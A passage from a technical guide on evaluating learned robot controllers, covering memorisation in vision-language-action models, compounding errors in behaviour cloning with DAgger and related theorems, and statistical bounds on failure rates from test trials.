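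In π0.5, the part of the network that processes the object's name did respond to the object's new position in the image. Zhang and colleagues then blocked two internal routes, one at a time. With neither route blocked, 29 of 200 runs reached the moved object, on a stricter count. That number fell to 0 when they stopped the instruction from influencing the image features, and rose to 64 when they instead stopped it from influencing the action directly. π0.5 was therefore locating the object, but a remembered position carried by the direct route often overrode the new one. Blocking the direct route in the original scenes made almost no difference, with 199 of 200 runs still reaching the object, so no test in those scenes could have revealed the conflict.

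Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct route raised success on moved objects from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent without retraining, while success on the original tasks fell from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. A controller that fails when objects are moved may therefore still have the skill to act elsewhere, although it cannot be relied on to do so as supplied.

### A controller trained on re-arranged scenes

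RageVLA, published in November 2026, is a deliberate attempt to make replay useless. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, generated new demonstrations by moving the objects in the old ones. They cut each human recording into phases such as approach, grasp and place, and tied each phase to the object it acts on. If $T_{e,t}$ is the gripper's position and orientation at time $t$ of the recording, $T_o$ is that of the object, and $\tilde T_o$ is the object's new position and orientation, the new gripper motion is

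$$\tilde T_{e,t}=\tilde T_o\,T_o^{-1}\,T_{e,t}.$$

The product $T_o^{-1}T_{e,t}$ is the gripper's pose relative to the object, and multiplying by $\tilde T_o$ gives the corresponding gripper pose for the object's new position. If the gripper came down from ten centimetres above the can in the recording, it does the same wherever the can now stands.

In most of the new scenes, objects could be anywhere within the arm's reach, while others moved the task to another room or table surface. A language model also wrote 20 paraphrases of each instruction. Singh and Kanjilal simulated every new motion and kept only those that completed the task, leaving 132,610 training runs. They also gave the controller a separate perception network that lists the objects in view and their positions, accurate to about three millimetres. The network that chooses the actions receives this list along with compressed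 camera images and the instruction.

On LIBERO-PRO, RageVLA averages 0.55 over the tests with moved objects and changed tasks, while six earlier models average between 0 and 0.11. In a separate test on one group of tasks, the target was shifted by up to 28 centimetres along one axis of the table. At 28 centimetres, RageVLA still succeeded in 86.5 per cent of runs, while π0.5's success rate had fallen from 100 to 10.5 per cent. RageVLA succeeded in only 49.5 per cent of runs when the target was shifted the same distance along the other axis.

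A controller could still score highly on moved objects by memorising many motions that happen to cover the test layouts. Singh and Kanjilal checked this by giving each detected object another object's position and leaving the camera images unchanged. Success fell from 0.965 to 0.215 in LIBERO's original layouts, where replaying a stored motion would have worked best. The controller was therefore steering by the listed positions, so if the perception network confuses two objects, the arm will probably go to the wrong one.

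RageVLA's lead over earlier models is smaller than the headline figures suggest. When LIBERO-PRO changes a task, it rewrites the instruction inside the task file, but the benchmark's usual loading software takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. A model tested that way is given the old instruction but scored on the new one. RageVLA received the new instruction, and nobody has established which instruction each earlier model received. In an independent rerun, π0.5 scored 0.27 on moved objects and, with the new instruction, 0.26 on changed tasks, compared with 0.01 in the published table. Its average is then about 0.27, so RageVLA scores about twice as high, not five times. In their own runs on three of the four groups of tasks, Zhang and colleagues obtained similar figures for π0.5, 31.7 per cent on moved objects and 29.6 per cent on changed tasks. *When Instructions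 Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) also uses a corrected version of the loading software.

One result for RageVLA helps test this explanation. The re-arranged data varied positions, surroundings and wording, but not the colours and textures of objects. When LIBERO-PRO changed the appearance of objects in the group of longest tasks, RageVLA scored 0.45, while π0.5 scored 0.92.

### How an overall score hides the failure

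OpenVLA scored zero on LIBERO-PRO in all eight combinations of task group and change where objects were moved or tasks were changed. Its overall score is still 0.52 because that is an average over 20 combinations, and nearly all its credit came from changes that leave the old motion correct.

Results from late 2026 are much better overall and still very uneven. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, trained a model called ABot-M0 on LIBERO, where it succeeded in 96.75 per cent of runs. Without further training it succeeded in 80.03 per cent on LIBERO-Plus. Fei and colleagues had earlier reached almost the same total by retraining OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. The success rates for each kind of change, in per cent, show how different the two controllers are:

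| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT after varied training | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6 | 92.8 | 65.7 |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | 60.8 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 | 83.9 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Sensor noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| All runs | 67.9 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

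ABot-M0 is the better choice for a factory that can bolt its cameras in place but cannot fix the arm's starting pose, and the retrained OpenVLA-OFT is better for one with the opposite constraint. Their total scores differ by only half a point, so the totals don't help in choosing between them. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a higher total, 87.8 per cent, with a different pattern of scores: 96.2 per cent with the starting pose changed, but 60.9 per cent with the camera moved and 58.4 per cent with the layout changed.

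### Scale, varied data or explicit perception

Developers disagree about how to prevent memorisation, and the answer affects what an assessor should request from them. The number of parameters seems to matter least. RageVLA has about a sixteenth as many parameters as π0.5, and nearly tripling the size of its action network raised its LIBERO-PRO total only from 0.72 to 0.73. On RoboTwin, a benchmark of two-armed tasks, Ma and colleagues found that ABot-M0 improved from 80.6 to 85.5 per cent as its language-and-vision network grew from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, then fell to 83.8 per cent at 9 billion. Each figure comes from a single training run. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a 56-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that matched a multi-billion-parameter version of OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus.

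The main evidence for scale is π0.5, which scored 84.6 per cent in that comparison, well ahead of the small model. However, π0 is the same size as π0.5 and does far worse when objects move, so π0.5's broader training is a more likely explanation than its size. A large quantity of data isn't enough either. Xing and colleagues examined three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a drink can, a task that occurs only in a different part of the collection.

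The evidence is clearest for varied data, because researchers have changed the data while keeping the model the same. The retraining of OpenVLA-OFT is one such comparison, although its training scenes came from the same generator as the test scenes. Xing and colleagues ran another on a real robot arm. They trained π0 to handle two objects, each recorded from a different camera viewpoint, and then asked it to handle each object from the other viewpoint. It succeeded in 20 per cent of trials. After they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, success rose to 75 per cent, and the arm stopped performing the wrong task. Adding computer-generated images of the two original objects from the missing viewpoints instead raised success from 20 to 55 per cent.

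Variation in the demonstrations helps only if it doesn't identify the task. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because the viewpoint now identified the task more precisely.

A robot can also create variation by practising. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026), a controller given a single demonstration attempted the right task but seldom finished it. Reinforcement learning made it reliable in nearby layouts, and gradually widening the range of starting states extended that reliability further without more demonstrations. Tasks that required a new way of handling the object remained difficult. About six hours of practice improved success on a real two-armed robot.

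There is also real-robot evidence for explicit perception, which means giving the controller the locations of objects instead of leaving it to infer them. *Grounded Action Model* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller built on a network trained to locate named objects in three dimensions. On a two-armed robot, this controller and π0.5 each succeeded in 19 of 20 trials in familiar conditions. When the visual conditions changed, the new controller succeeded in 17 of 20 and π0.5 in 4 of 20. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of either rate, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. In the RoboTwin experiments, the action part of the system learned only from tidy scenes, yet the system achieved the best result in cluttered ones, 47.6 per cent against 30.4 for the next model. Varied robot demonstrations are therefore not always necessary. But the comparison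 is between whole systems, and this one also blanks out everything in the image except the arm and the chosen objects, which may account for part of the gain.

The blocked routes in π0.5 showed that locating the object is not enough. RageVLA combines varied data with explicit perception, but Singh and Kanjilal did not measure how much either contributes alone. All their results come from simulation, and the simulator supplied the exact object positions used to train the perception network.

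What a network is trained to predict also affects its performance. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, kept one model's data and architecture fixed but trained it to predict a compact description of an image of the near future instead of generating the image itself. Success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 65.3 to 80.0 per cent. A developer's claim to have used a large model, varied data or a perception module therefore can't replace a test of the finished controller.

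### Testing for memorisation

An assessor should start by listing everything that stayed the same throughout the demonstrations or always changed together, including object positions, camera mounting, the arm's starting pose, lighting, instruction wording, and which object appeared in which scene. The controller may have learned to use any of these as a shortcut. Developers should say which of them their augmentation varied, since those they left alone are the most likely to cause trouble, as appearance did for RageVLA.

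The assessor then changes one entry at a time and leaves the rest as recorded. The changes should grow in steps up to the largest expected in use, because a controller that tolerates a change of seven centimetres may fail at twenty. Every altered task must remain possible. Singh and Kanjilal found that in half of the tasks in one LIBERO-PRO test, a 35-centimetre shift had put the object beyond the arm's reach. The assessor should also confirm which instruction the controller received.

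Success rates alone do not identify memorisation, because an arm can also fail by reaching the right place and dropping the object. Recording where the gripper first closes distinguishes this from reaching for a memorised position. Moving an object and requesting a different one should be separate tests, since either the scene or the wording of the instruction may prompt the controller to recall a target. Two further tests are to remove the target and to give a meaningless instruction. In both, the arm should not carry out the task. If the controller has a separate perception stage, the assessor can replace that stage's output with false object positions and see whether the arm follows them.

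Testing one change at a time can still overstate how well a controller will perform. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT and found that it performed worse than expected from its results on each change alone. Combinations that will be common in use, such as evening light and a shifted camera, therefore need their own trials.

The report should give the number of trials and the success rate for each factor, not just an overall mean, because the remedy depends on which factor causes the failures. If the controller fails only when the camera moves, the operator can fix the camera in place and stop the robot if the camera shifts. If it fails when the object moves, and objects will move in use, the developers have to retrain it and the assessor has to repeat the tests on the new version.

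## Checking whether small errors grow when the controller runs

Tests for memorisation change the scene before a run starts, but small errors can compound and carry a controller into unfamiliar situations even when the scene is unchanged. This problem appeared in one of the earliest neural networks to steer a vehicle on real roads. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a small network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and returned a steering direction. Pomerleau trained it on simulated road images. A later version learned in about five minutes from a person driving a converted van.

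In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau pointed out that a person keeps to the centre of the road, so recordings of human driving contain no examples of how to get back there after straying. He used software to create the missing examples, shifting and rotating each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to six degrees off course. The software also changed the steering label to one that would return the van to the driver's intended path. Networks trained this way drove at up to 20 miles per hour.

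The idea is still in use. Waymo (2018) described bending the middle of a recorded trajectory away from the expert's path while keeping its start and end, so that the training data includes examples of recovery. Such synthetic data covers only the deviations its designers thought of. A typical four-minute training run for ALVINN included few if any passing cars. Pomerleau (1992) reported in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* that such rare scenes could make the steering erratic until he added modelled versions of them to the training set.

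### How a rare mistake becomes a large cost

Suppose the obstacle-avoiding vehicle can only turn left, go straight or turn right, and that a cloned controller picks a different action from the expert's with average probability $\varepsilon$, measured on states from the expert's own runs. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1 and a run lasts $T$ steps, so the total cost of a run is at most $T$. If every mistake added one unit of cost and had no effect on later steps, the controller's total cost would be $T\varepsilon$ higher than the expert's on average.

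Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the true figure can be far higher. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the controller and $\pi^*$ the expert. The argument is short. Until its first mistake, the controller passes through the same states as the expert, so the measured error rate applies. The error rates at the $T$ steps average $\varepsilon$ and therefore add up to $T\varepsilon$, which limits the fraction of runs that contain any mistake at all. After a mistake the controller may be in a state for which it has no data, and the only safe assumption is that every remaining step costs a full unit. So at most a fraction $T\varepsilon$ of runs each lose at most $T$ units, which gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

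With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the length of the vehicle's five-second run, the limit is 10 units. Without compounding it would be 0.1. The limit of 10 is attainable if all the mistakes fall on the first step, since one run in ten then goes wrong immediately and loses all 100 units. If a mistake is equally likely at every step, as in the informal derivation that Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give, the expected loss is

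$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\approx 4.9.$$

Over 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, the formula allows a loss of 1,000 units, the largest possible loss for a run of that length. An accuracy of 99.9 per cent on the expert's states therefore gives some assurance about a five-second run but none about a 50-second one.

This is a worst case, because many real mistakes are harmless and the next action corrects them. Whether the controller can correct a mistake depends on what it learned to do off the expert's path, and more demonstrations of the same kind may not teach it. Ross and colleagues cloned a human player's steering in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space. Recording more laps did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the laps were nearly all alike. In a Mario game, the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always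 jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings contained no examples of what to do when standing right next to one.

### Asking the expert about the controller's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects data in the states that the controller itself reaches:

1. Record the expert and train a first controller on the recordings.
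2. Run that controller and save the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action was right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the engineers keep the version that does best in validation. They can also let the expert take some of the actions during step 2, which helps in early rounds, when the controller would otherwise spend time in states that a better version will never visit. In the kart game, with one lap per round, the controller never fell off the track after 15 rounds. A controller trained with an earlier iterative method still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

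The guarantee behind DAgger depends on how much harm one wrong action can do. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A controller with error rate $\varepsilon$ on the states that it visits itself then satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon.$$

If the expert can always repair a mistake at a cost of three units, the limit in the earlier example is 0.3 units instead of 10. For the vehicle, a wrong turn in open space might add that little cost. But after a wrong turn just in front of a cylinder, no driver could avoid the collision, so $u$ is close to $T$ and the limit is again about $T^2\varepsilon$.

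DAgger also has to find a controller with a low error rate on the states that controller visits. Ross and colleagues prove that it can if some available controller does well on all the data collected and the learning method has "no regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single controller chosen in hindsight. They guarantee no regret by assuming a strongly convex loss, which has one minimum and curves upwards in every direction. The loss for the linear controller in the kart game is strongly convex, but losses for deep networks generally are not. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to $uT$.

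Access to the expert does not help in every problem. Rajaraman and colleagues constructed tasks in which the loss grows with the square of the run length for any learning method, even one that can query the expert during its runs. In states that nobody has visited, the learner has no data on what the expert would do or on the effects of its own actions.

Step 2 is also the dangerous one, because it means running an unfinished controller until it gets into trouble. A fall in a game is harmless, but *ADAPS* (2019) points out that collecting recovery data from road accidents is impractical because vehicles are expensive and people could be injured. For insulin dosing, a faulty controller would have to give a patient the wrong doses so that a doctor could label the results. Even when the states are safe, somebody has to label thousands of them. Where this is impractical, developers can run DAgger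 in a simulator, and an assessor should then check whether the simulator's recovery situations resemble the real ones.

### Errors that grow by a constant factor

Counting mistakes makes sense when there are three possible actions. But a real steering command is a number, and a cloned controller will almost never match the expert's number exactly. We therefore need to know how large its errors are and whether they grow once they have pushed the machine off course.

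Suppose the controller adds one centimetre of fresh deviation at every step, and that the machine and controller together multiply the existing deviation by a factor $a$:

$$e_{t+1}=a\,e_t+0.01,\qquad e_0=0,$$

with $e_t$ in metres. The solution is $e_t=0.01\,(a^t-1)/(a-1)$. With $a=1.1$, the deviation after 50 steps is about 11.6 metres. With $a=0.9$, each step removes a tenth of the old deviation, and the total never reaches 0.1 metres however long the run lasts.

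Better accuracy on the demonstrations helps little in the first case. Cutting the fresh error to a tenth delays a given deviation by only about 24 steps, because $1.1^{24}$ is about 10. Lowering $a$ below 1 solves the problem, but $a$ doesn't appear in the loss that cloning minimises. It depends on how the controller responds when it is off course, and the expert's recordings may contain no off-course states.

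### Two machines that produce the same recordings

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a cloned controller can suffer this kind of growth even when the machine settles down by itself. In their setting, states and actions are continuous, the expert is smooth and never acts at random, and the learner receives only recordings of the expert, without a model of the machine or a chance to experiment. The machine is also stable in a strong sense. If two copies start in different states and receive the same commands, the gap between them after $t$ steps is at most $C\rho^t$ times the initial gap, for fixed numbers $C$ and $\rho<1$. The same holds when the expert controls both copies.

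Even so, for some families of such tasks, every learning method that returns a smooth, deterministic controller does badly on at least one task. If $\varepsilon_n$ is the error a good method can reach on the expert's states with $n$ demonstrations, the closed-loop cost on that task after $T$ steps is at least of order $1.05^T\varepsilon_n$, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the controller is. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result also covers controllers that add the same kind of random noise in every state, and applies to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data alone.

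The proof rests on two machines that the recordings cannot tell apart. Each has a state with two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. For one choice of the numbers in the proof, the first coordinate moves as follows under a command $u$:

$$\text{machine A: } x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+0.3\,y_t+u_t,\qquad \text{machine B: } x_{t+1}=-0.95\,x_t+0.3\,y_t+u_t.$$

The expert on machine A uses $u=-1.2x-0.3y$ and the expert on machine B uses $u=0.95x-0.3y$, so each brings $x$ to zero in one step. The relevant demonstrations all begin with $x=0$. In these demonstrations, both experts give the command $-0.3y$, $x$ stays at zero, and $y$ shrinks by the same factor on both machines, so the two sets of recordings are identical.

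A smooth controller that fits the demonstrations must behave approximately like $u=ax-0.3y$ near them, but the data don't determine $a$. If a small error makes $x$ nonzero, machine A multiplies it by $1.2+a$ at each step and machine B by $-0.95+a$. The error shrinks on A only if $a$ is below −0.2 and on B only if $a$ is above −0.05, so no value of $a$ works for both. The best compromise, $a=-0.125$, makes the error grow by 7.5 per cent per step on either machine, so a deviation of 0.01 becomes about 14 after 100 steps.

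Machine A is stable when left alone because $y$ pulls $x$ back. The cloned command $-0.3y$ cancels that pull, so imitating the expert correctly on the recorded states removes what kept the machine stable. Sending no commands would keep both machines stable but would not imitate the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues complete the construction with a second group of starting states, where the expert's action follows a curve that no finite set of demonstrations determines exactly. This causes the small initial error.

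In a numerical version of this task, the cloned controller's loss on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but the controller performed worse in closed loop. Random commands did better than every learned controller the researchers tried because the machine damped the effects of the random commands.

An accurate model of the machine would remove this difficulty, because engineers could use it to reject unstable controllers. The problem is worse if the machine is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can then double at every step, growing about a thousandfold in ten steps, for any method that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs. This includes methods that return randomised controllers or controllers with memory.

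### Why discrete actions can avoid the problem

A result from the previous year seems to contradict all this. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the length of a run need not matter at all. They train with the log loss, which charges the controller $-\log p$ when it gave the expert's action probability $p$. Added up over a run, this is the charge for the whole sequence of actions. For an expert that never acts at random, the controller's extra cost is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

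$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the most a whole run can cost, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate controllers and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. With a cost of 1 for a failed run, a million candidates, $\delta=0.01$ and 10,000 demonstrations, the limit is about 0.015, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof uses the probability that the controller disagrees with the expert anywhere in a run. This probability is the same along the expert's runs as along the controller's, because the two coincide until the first disagreement. If it is low on the demonstrations, it is equally low when the controller runs, with no penalty for the change of states. The $T^2\varepsilon$ limit is still correct for a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead show how many demonstrations are enough to make disagreement unlikely over the whole run.

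Their result requires the expert to be one of the candidate controllers, which nobody can check for a human driver. It also requires the controller to use the same weights at every step, as most neural networks do. If the controller has separate rules for each step, the number of candidates grows with the run length, and longer runs again weaken the guarantee. If each step can add a full unit of cost, $R$ equals $T$ and the limit grows in proportion to the run length. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the error falls more slowly as demonstrations accumulate.

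A controller with discrete actions can match the expert exactly, for example by learning to choose "left" whenever the expert does. This is the decisive difference from the exponential result. Simchowitz and colleagues show that with continuous commands, a learner may come within about $1/n$ of a smooth expert and still have no chance of reproducing its commands exactly. The probability of disagreement is then 1 in every run, which makes the limit of Foster and colleagues uninformative. Rounding the commands to a few fixed values makes exact matches possible again, but it introduces a rounding error, which the machine can amplify like any other error.

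Both theorems are therefore true, but neither is enough to predict what a particular robot will do. The exponential result proves that bad cases exist among machines that look harmless, but it doesn't show that they are common. Foster and colleagues also cloned a controller for a simulated two-legged walker with continuous actions, and the clone's performance did not get worse as the runs became longer.

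### Chunks, randomness and wider data

The exponential result for stable machines covers controllers that choose each action smoothly from the current state. Committing to a chunk of several actions breaks that assumption, and in the numerical task, chunking prevented the exponential growth. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues explain why in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, first posted in July 2025. During a chunk, the controller does not react to the deviation, so a stable machine has time to shrink it. Suppose each new decision can enlarge a deviation fivefold at worst, and the machine then shrinks it by a tenth per step. After 16 steps, the deviation is at most $5\times0.9^{16}\approx0.93$ times its original size.

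Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough chunks, the squared deviation over a run is at most a constant, independent of run length, times the squared action error on the expert's states. The proof requires the machine to be stable without feedback and the controller to be stable on the model of the machine implicit in its predictions, though that model need not be accurate. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the machine, so short chunks can be enough. The controller has to execute the chunk, not just predict it. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing somewhat longer chunks raised success sharply, while predicting a long sequence and replanning after every action did not give the same benefit.

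This may help explain why the simulated arms that Park and Levine trained did so much better with half-second chunks. Many robot arms receive target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them, so the network is controlling a system that is already stable. A machine without such a controller can do worse with chunks. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Chunks also leave the network without new observations while they run. In half a second, the obstacle-avoiding vehicle would cover 1.25 metres.

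Another way around the theorem is to randomise the controller's actions. Diffusion policies, which are now common in robotics, start from random noise and refine it into an action, so the spread of their actions can differ from state to state. In the numerical task, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning, and adding chunks improved it further. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate how randomness can help with a machine that multiplies a deviation by either $\rho$ or $-\rho$, without the learner knowing which. A controller can guess the sign at random at each step and issue the command that would cancel the deviation. A correct guess removes the deviation for good, and a wrong guess multiplies it by $2\rho$. With $\rho=1.1$, only about one run in 1,000 still has a deviation after ten steps, but in that run it has grown more than 2,600-fold. An assessor who watched 100 runs would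 probably see no failure. The researchers regard their evidence for complex controllers as preliminary. They also prove that a broad class of smooth randomised controllers still performs worse in closed loop than its error on the demonstrations would suggest.

The most widely applicable remedy is to change the data. Any recording of machine A or B with $x$ away from zero would show which expert was acting, and so which value of $a$ to copy. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the demonstrations spread smoothly enough around the expert's usual path, ordinary cloning keeps errors from growing exponentially, even on a machine that would be unstable without the expert.

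Zhang and colleagues give a simple way to obtain such data. While the expert is in control, a computer adds a small random disturbance to each command before the machine executes it, but records the command the expert intended. The next state is slightly off course, and the expert's next command shows how to recover. The learned controller's mistakes would also alter the commands, so the disturbances produce the most data in the directions where those mistakes would grow fastest. When half the demonstrations contain disturbances and half do not, the ratio of the squared deviation to the squared error on the demonstrations grows at most in proportion to the run length.

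On HalfCheetah, large enough disturbances improved cloning about as much as DAgger did, even though the researchers collected all the data in one round. Recording the disturbed commands instead of the intended ones ruined performance. Adding disturbances is safer than DAgger because a competent expert stays in charge throughout, but engineers still have to limit the disturbances on a road or in a patient. The theory also assumes that the machine and the expert are both smooth, and Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform noise may not suit highly dexterous robots.

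### Measuring growth in a finished controller

None of these theorems gives the growth factor for a particular machine, so the assessor has to measure it. The easiest test to run is open-loop evaluation, in which engineers feed recorded observations to the controller and compare its actions with the expert's. Because the controller's actions do not affect the observations that follow, this test measures only the new error at each step. Closed-loop evaluation lets the controller act, so engineers can see whether that error grows or shrinks over later steps.

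The closed-loop runs should use the final system's settings, including its update rate and delays, and should last as long as the longest uninterrupted run in use. Short runs can be badly misleading. In the example with one centimetre of new error per step, the deviation after ten steps is 16 centimetres if errors grow and 6.5 if they shrink, and both controllers might pass. After 25 steps, the deviations are 98 and 9 centimetres. As well as measuring the cost of each run, the assessor should plot the deviation from the expert's path on a logarithmic scale against time, so that exponential growth appears as a rising straight line.

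The assessor should test recovery separately, because the machine may happen not to stray during an ordinary run. The assessor starts two runs in the same case, pushes the machine slightly off course in one of them, and tracks the difference between them. If the push is ten centimetres, the difference after 20 steps is about 1.2 centimetres if it is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, and 67 centimetres if it is multiplied by 1.1. The pushes should vary in size and direction, and should especially include directions in which the demonstrations hardly vary. Machines A and B would pass any test that disturbed only $y$. Large pushes can also take the network well beyond its data, where its output may continue in a straight line or level off.

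When the controller fails to recover, the expert should try from the same state. If the expert succeeds, the developers can add recovery data or change the chunk length. If the expert fails too, more training on the expert's actions will not help, and the operator has to keep the machine out of such states, for instance by lowering its speed or leaving a wider margin around obstacles.

The remaining measurement is the gap between the two kinds of evaluation. In a simulator, a planning program or a human expert can label the states the controller reached itself, as in DAgger. An error rate of 0.1 per cent on held-out demonstrations and 5 per cent on those states would show that the controller is leaving the region its data cover. Where nobody can supply labels, the assessor can divide the deviation at the end of a run by the open-loop error and check how this ratio changes with run length.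 If the ratio roughly doubles when the run goes from 50 to 100 steps, errors are adding up. If they grew by a factor of 1.1 per step, as in the example, the ratio would rise almost 120-fold.

Randomised controllers need repeated runs from each starting state, because their failures can be rare and severe. If disturbing the system would endanger people, such as patients, the tests have to run in a simulator. The assessor then needs evidence that the simulator reproduces the real system's response to disturbances, not just its normal operation.

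The assessor should keep the cost of every complete run to help bound the failure rate. That calculation should leave out runs with deliberate pushes unless similar disturbances occur just as often in ordinary use.

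## Bounding the failure rate with fresh test trials

A controller that passes the tests for memorisation and compounding error will still fail sometimes, and the assessor needs a limit on how often. The simplest guarantee requires no knowledge of the network, the machine or the training method. The assessor freezes the controller, draws new cases at random, runs it in closed loop on each case, and converts the number of failures into an upper limit on the true risk. The conversion is short, and most errors occur before it, when people decide what to count.

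### Defining a failure

Success must be defined by a rule that a stranger could apply to a recording of a run. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. In one paper, a grasp was successful if the hand held the object ten centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another required only half a second in simulation. A grip that slips after five seconds fails the first rule and passes the second. The rule must also cover retries and human help because, as Gao and colleagues note, 90 per cent success with retries is not the same as 90 per cent success at the first attempt.

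Someone must then use the rule to score each trial. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, set out best practices for robot trials. According to Abuelsamen, these include writing the success criteria before the first run and having someone else score the results. Human scoring is slow, so some developers use a neural network to score trials from video. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, compared about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and found that the cheaper and quicker a score was to obtain, the less it revealed about the task. Gao and colleagues describe one such network whose balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, fell from 99 per cent on its training videos to 62 per cent on test videos.

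If the scorer misses some failures, any bound based on its reports will be too low. If people have checked the scorer and found that it misses at most a fifth of failures, the assessor should divide the bound by 0.8, so a bound of 8 per cent on reported failures becomes 10 per cent on real ones.

### Choosing the independent unit

A bound on the failure rate depends on the number of independent draws from the distribution, which can be much smaller than the number of recorded results. Steps within a run never count as separate draws, and complete tasks may not either. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, a robot does several jobs without a reset, so each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left. The paper therefore treats the whole run as the statistical unit.

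Counting trials that share a setup as independent can greatly overstate the sample size. Suppose a robot arm handles ten objects ten times each without a failure. If the hundred runs were independent, they would put the failure rate below 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But if the arm either always or never succeeds with a given object, repeat runs with that object add no information. The sample is then ten objects, and ten successes only put the failure rate on new objects below 26 per cent, at the same confidence.

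Real cases usually lie between these extremes. If there are $J$ objects with $m$ runs each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the costs of two runs with the same object, the average is about as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Jm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With 20 objects, five runs each and $\rho=0.5$, the 100 runs are worth about 33. Using a new object for every run avoids the problem. Where setting up a new object is expensive, the assessor can average the runs with each object and treat that average as a single graded cost.

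The right sampling unit depends on what the operator wants to claim. If a delivery robot will only ever drive ten known routes, the assessor can sample days and times on those routes. If it will drive new routes, the assessor needs to sample routes. Testing a sepsis alert on 10,000 patients in three hospitals gives a large sample for a claim about future patients in those hospitals, but a sample of three for a claim about hospitals in general. Abuelsamen calculates that estimating the success rate on unseen objects to within ten percentage points takes about 93 objects. Of the 40 surveyed papers that stated how many unseen objects they used, half tested on ten or fewer.

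### Freezing the controller and drawing the cases

Freezing must cover the computer as well as the controller's weights and settings. Gao and colleagues report that storing one robot controller's weights as 8-bit numbers cut its success rate from 71.3 to 58.1 per cent. The controller's developers attributed the drop to slower computation, because a 4-bit version without that delay succeeded in 71.9 per cent of runs. A bound established on a workstation may therefore not hold when the same weights run on a robot's onboard computer.

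Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, advise writing down the number of runs and the rule for sampling starting conditions before the first run. A random number generator should choose the cases, since people tend to place objects where they are easy to reach. Conditions have to stay the same throughout the test, or vary as they will in use. If evening light makes the task harder, runs that continue from afternoon into evening do not all come from the same distribution.

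### From a count to an upper limit

Suppose the cost is 0 or 1 and the controller fails in $k$ of $n$ independent runs. If its true risk is $R$, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of $k$ or fewer falls as $R$ rises. The exact upper limit $\bar R$ is the risk at which that probability has fallen to $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\bar R^{\,i}(1-\bar R)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

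Any risk above $\bar R$ would have produced so few failures with probability less than $\delta$. The limit is therefore too low only when the sample was unusually lucky, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. With no failures, only one term is left, so

$$(1-\bar R)^n=\delta,\qquad \bar R=1-\delta^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

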